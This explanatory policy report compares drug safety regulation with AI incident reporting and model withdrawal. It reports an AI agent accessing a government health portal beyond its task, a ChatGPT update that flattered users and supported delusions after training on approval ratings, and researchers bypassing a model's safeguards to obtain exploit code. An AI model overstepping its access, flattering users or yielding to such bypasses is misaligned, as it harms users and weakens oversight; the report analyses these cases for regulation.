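Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducibility tests to establish the conditions in which the failure occurs. They also recommend ablation tests, which remove or change one part of the system at a time to find out which part contributed.

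In an invented example, a health app gives a dangerous answer to a user's question. Investigators repeat the question 100 times with each of several setups:

| Setup | Dangerous answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original model and app instructions | 20 |
| Original model without the app's instructions | 1 |
| Different model with the app's instructions | 2 |

The failure mostly occurs when the model is combined with the app's instructions, so neither alone explains it. The app's developer could change the instructions, and the model's developer could make the model less sensitive to them.

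These tests require the original version of the model and a record of the conversation. The provider may have retired that version, and users may reasonably not want strangers to read their conversations. The tests also show why the model produced the answer but not whether the answer harmed the user, which depends on what the user did next and what they would have done without it.

Blaming the user can also hide a design fault. A single nurse who misreads a warning from an AI system may have made a mistake, but if 50 nurses misread it, the developer should probably change the warning. Balendran and colleagues therefore want reports to describe the working environment as well as the software.

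### Deliberate and rare harms

Report statistics work best for harms that recur and that victims notice. Criminals don't report their own use of AI, and a victim of fraud may not know that AI cloned the voice on the phone. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only with a rough measure of the whole population at risk, because nobody knows how many people the criminals targeted.

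Attackers also look for the cases in which a safeguard fails. If a million ordinary conversations produce no instructions for making a dangerous weapon, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in a million for similar conversations. That limit is little help in estimating the risk from someone who tries hundreds of wordings until one works, and who can then reuse or share that wording.

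Waiting for a pattern of reports would be reckless for the rarest catastrophes. Evans's criteria for drug reports require at least three cases, but one successful attack on a power grid would justify an investigation. Regulators could review every report of certain incidents, as the EMA recommends for designated medical events. They would also need to examine near misses. California's rule on deceptive models covers one kind of near miss, while the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

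Companies can't rely entirely on automated monitoring to find incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

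| Part of the delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 June to August | 44 to 74 days |
| Notification | August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | 18 June to 10 September | 84 days |

More than half of the total delay passed before OpenAI discovered the access, whichever day in August that was. A rule requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the news forward by 7 to 37 days. A 15-day limit would have brought it forward by at most 25 days, and by none if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. Neither rule would have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the access, and drug companies' reporting deadlines have the same limitation.

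California's and the EU's AI laws might not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Access to a government portal is not by itself one of California's four reportable events, and the EU requires a report only when one of its listed harms occurs. Both laws also have companies report to their own authorities. Australia would have needed its own rule, or an agreement with California or the EU to pass on such reports.

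Faster detection would have depended mainly on OpenAI. A drug company can't watch what happens to each patient, but the provider of a hosted agent can record the websites the agent visits and the actions it takes. If OpenAI had such records for this agent, checking them promptly for access to government systems could have revealed the problem in June.

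## Restricting or withdrawing a released AI model

If OpenAI finds a fault in a model that runs on its own servers, it can change the model or switch it off for every user within about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because copies of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) are on other people's computers. Drugs fall between these cases, because a manufacturer can end the supply but pharmacies and patients may go on using what they have.

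| | Drug | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault | A new label or formula arrives with later supplies | The provider changes the model for everyone | The developer can publish a better version, but users can keep the old one |
| Limiting use | Rules for doctors and pharmacies | The provider blocks certain users or requests | Data centres can refuse to run it |
| Ending supply | Sales stop | The provider switches it off | Download sites can remove it |
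| What remains | Stock, until it runs out or expires | Nothing that users can run | Copies that people can run and share indefinitely |

Some Canadian pharmacies still had thalidomide two months after its withdrawal, but the remaining supply shrank as patients took the tablets. Running a downloaded AI model doesn't use it up. If 1,000 people have copies and 990 delete theirs after a warning, any of the other ten can upload the model again.

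Authorities can still make a downloaded model harder to use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more effective. A small model on a laptop is much harder to reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

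### The GPT-4o rollback

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable in April 2025 shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Users reported that the chatbot supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
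| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April | It concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | It begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | It publishes a first statement |

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were referring to its tone and style, and none of the tests required for a launch measured excessive agreeableness. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

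The user test was poor evidence on this question. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training signals. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and it will then do well in a test based on such ratings. Hill warned about a similar problem, in which repeated studies share a flaw. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from a different method and so deserved more weight than OpenAI gave it.

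OpenAI has since promised to test for excessive agreeableness and to let behavioural problems block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative. Its account includes no test results, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

The rollback was fast because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled every copy of the new one. The rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice, such as stopping their medication.

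### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

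| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The department issues the order and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department allows named organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | It withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reports. These accounts are compatible, since the Amazon report could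 have prompted the evaluation.

Anthropic replied that the danger was not specific to Fable. It gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, and all of them could do it. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models that no US order could switch off. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was defending its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

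Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to find and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

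Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. It remains unclear how much weight the new classifier and the promises each carried.

If the order was a false alarm, it was fairly short, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But customers lost access to Fable for 19 days, the cybersecurity partners lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

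Six days after the order, four members of Congress asked the department which tests it relied on, whether other models could do the same things, and what would lead it to restore access. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether officials had first given the company a chance to fix the problem. When a drug is suspended as an imminent hazard, the law at least guarantees its manufacturer an expedited hearing.

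### Monitoring open weights before restricting them

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict existing ones. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It proposed collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds, and acting if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

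The evidence would come from audits, safety tests and research on how people use models. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each one, and possible responses. An indicator might be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

NTIA wanted officials to test closed models as well as open ones, because what closed models can do today indicates what open models will do later. It called the time between the two the "policymaking runway". The FDA can take ten months to impose a restriction programme on a drug already on sale. If open models reached a capability nine months after closed ones, a process that slow, started when the closed models reached it, would finish a month after open models had the capability.

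An appendix to NTIA's report uses a grid to apply the method to models that help people build a weapon. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not as real thresholds. The columns show who could build the weapon with a model's help, and the cells show whether officials might restrict models, materials, or customers' further training of closed models ("fine-tuning").

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
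|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

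Whether a model warrants action could therefore change from year to year, depending on how tightly the law controls the materials. Restricting materials is also effective against people who already have the weights.

The US government has not restricted open weights since then. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House finished the details in August but did not plan to publish them. American companies' open-weight models are exempt, according to reports including Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026), but sources told The Daily Signal that the scheme could cover them later (*SCOOP*, 2026).

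Officials have also considered making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that they have stopped short of punishing Chinese developers. All this fits NTIA's advice against early restrictions. NTIA also recommended thresholds, but it is not public whether anyone has set them. The reviews of closed models could supply the early warning NTIA wanted, but the exemption leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

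### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says its AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. The office can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR.

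The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about how a provider meets its duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the Office moves towards formal measures, the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. As of early October 2026, there were no public reports of the Commission using its formal powers against a model.

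The Commission gives no time limit for the informal talks, so they could drag on as the Vioxx label negotiations did. But the Commission can impose a result, which the FDA could not do in 2001. A recall of an open-weight model could stop downloads from the provider but would not delete copies that people already have.

### Classifying incidents by phase

Both NTIA's thresholds and the Commission's powers require somebody to judge when a problem has become serious. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose making that judgement the way health agencies do in an epidemic, by assigning each type of incident to a phase:

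| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Cases are sporadic |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Cases stay at a high level relative to use |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe |
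| Rare, mitigated | Cases are infrequent and mild |

Oversight would change with the phase, from early monitoring and trials in controlled settings to compulsory incident reports, audits and recertification. A type of incident can move back a phase if a control stops working.

Abraham and colleagues tried the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database listed only 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and 57% of months had none. They concluded that statistical models could not determine the phase from such data alone, and that experts should decide with the models' help. For deepfake fraud, they had no equivalent of miles driven, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

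An expert panel could also consider things that a count leaves out, such as a new safeguard. But the self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, and a provider might replace a hosted model several times in that period. Like other methods based on incident reports, the phases suit recurring problems such as fraud much better than a single catastrophe.

### Independent access to raw data

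Outside researchers could have assessed Vioxx sooner with Merck's trial data, and GSK's patient records later showed heart attacks that were missing from its summaries of the rosiglitazone trials. For an AI model, the equivalent records are test results, conversation logs and the exact version that was running. In the Fable dispute, the government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the public could not examine either side's tests.

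AI records can be more dangerous to share than drug records, because a working method of bypassing safeguards is useful to attackers as soon as they read it. Conversation logs can also contain users' secrets. These risks are a good reason to restrict access to vetted reviewers, but not to leave the judgement to the two parties. CAISI was not an independent reviewer of the Fable order, because it belongs to the department that issued it.

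### Agreed tests of rival explanations

Merck and its critics argued for years over whether naproxen explained the VIGOR result. APPROVe, the placebo-controlled trial that led to the withdrawal of Vioxx, was running for most of that time, but Merck had designed it to study bowel growths, not heart attacks. The dispute over Fable was easier to test. If the government thought the model gave attackers something new, both sides could have chosen a set of tasks, agreed which result would count against the order, and then run the tasks on Fable and its competitors.

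However, negotiating a test takes time, and the company earns money while its product stays on sale. A regulator could avoid rewarding delay by setting a deadline and choosing the test itself if the talks fail. The regulator and the company may also disagree about what a result means. If nine models can all write the same exploit, this could mean that Fable adds no danger, or that all nine need better safeguards.

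### Triggers set before release

A company or regulator that decides in advance what would justify a restriction can't raise the standard once a restriction would reduce sales. NTIA's thresholds would work this way. OpenAI could have had a rule that any unexplained concern from an expert tester postpones a launch until someone investigates it.

A list of triggers can cover only the harms people have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for excessive agreeableness. Numerical triggers also go out of date. A 2023 US executive order described the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, but NTIA notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, soon beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Triggers are therefore more useful for starting an investigation than for deciding its outcome, and the list should include unexplained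 anomalies.

### Graduated action

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before it restored the old version, and the Commerce Department readmitted selected Mythos users before everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter whose annex listed the approved organisations. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A narrow bypass might then lead to a patch, and a broad one to a suspension.

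A partial restriction works only if there is a way to enforce it. The order against Fable applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to identify them and had to cut off everybody. Similarly, European regulators suspended the drug rosiglitazone partly because they could not control who received it.

People who favour decisive action have a good objection to the whole ladder. An attacker may need only a few hours, so a regulator who starts with the mildest step could act too late to prevent the harm. The order of steps should therefore depend on how fast the harm could spread. Starting with a patch is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters its users, but if a model is helping someone attack a power grid, the provider should switch it off first and restore access in stages.

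### Why precaution moves to the release of weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer take most of these later steps. Because nobody can end a harmful release, the loss from it is larger, so under the earlier decision rule a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify withholding the weights.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model enables 100 units of harm a month for three years. Publishing the weights at once has an expected harm of 0.05 × 3,600 = 180 units. The developer could instead offer the model only on its own servers for three months and publish the weights if no problem appears. If this trial reveals the harm in two cases out of three, the expected harm falls to 70 units, with 15 during the trial and 55 from the cases it misses. But everyone would wait three months for the weights, and a false alarm could delay a harmless model for much longer.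 The trial might also miss harms that appear only when people remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so testers would have to try removing them too.

Open weights have substantial benefits. Microsoft (2026) stresses that anyone can inspect, modify and run such models on their own equipment. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer them, so competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Nobody can switch these models off remotely, which makes a dangerous one impossible to recall but also protects users of a safe one from a mistaken recall. After the Fable order, some European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch".

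Holding back weights also achieves less if others publish similar ones. NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not adopt the same limits. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open models in the United States would cede leadership to other countries, and denies that they are inherently less secure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that even Anthropic, which keeps its leading models closed, opposes a blanket ban. These are good arguments against banning open weights in general, but weaker ones against delaying a particular model that would give the public a dangerous capability for the first time.

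The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading US companies publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, antitrust law would let the companies cooperate on security. A schedule would put pressure on evaluators to finish. This matters because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights but may have little reason to. The drug Bendectin similarly stayed off the US market long after the evidence had largely cleared it.
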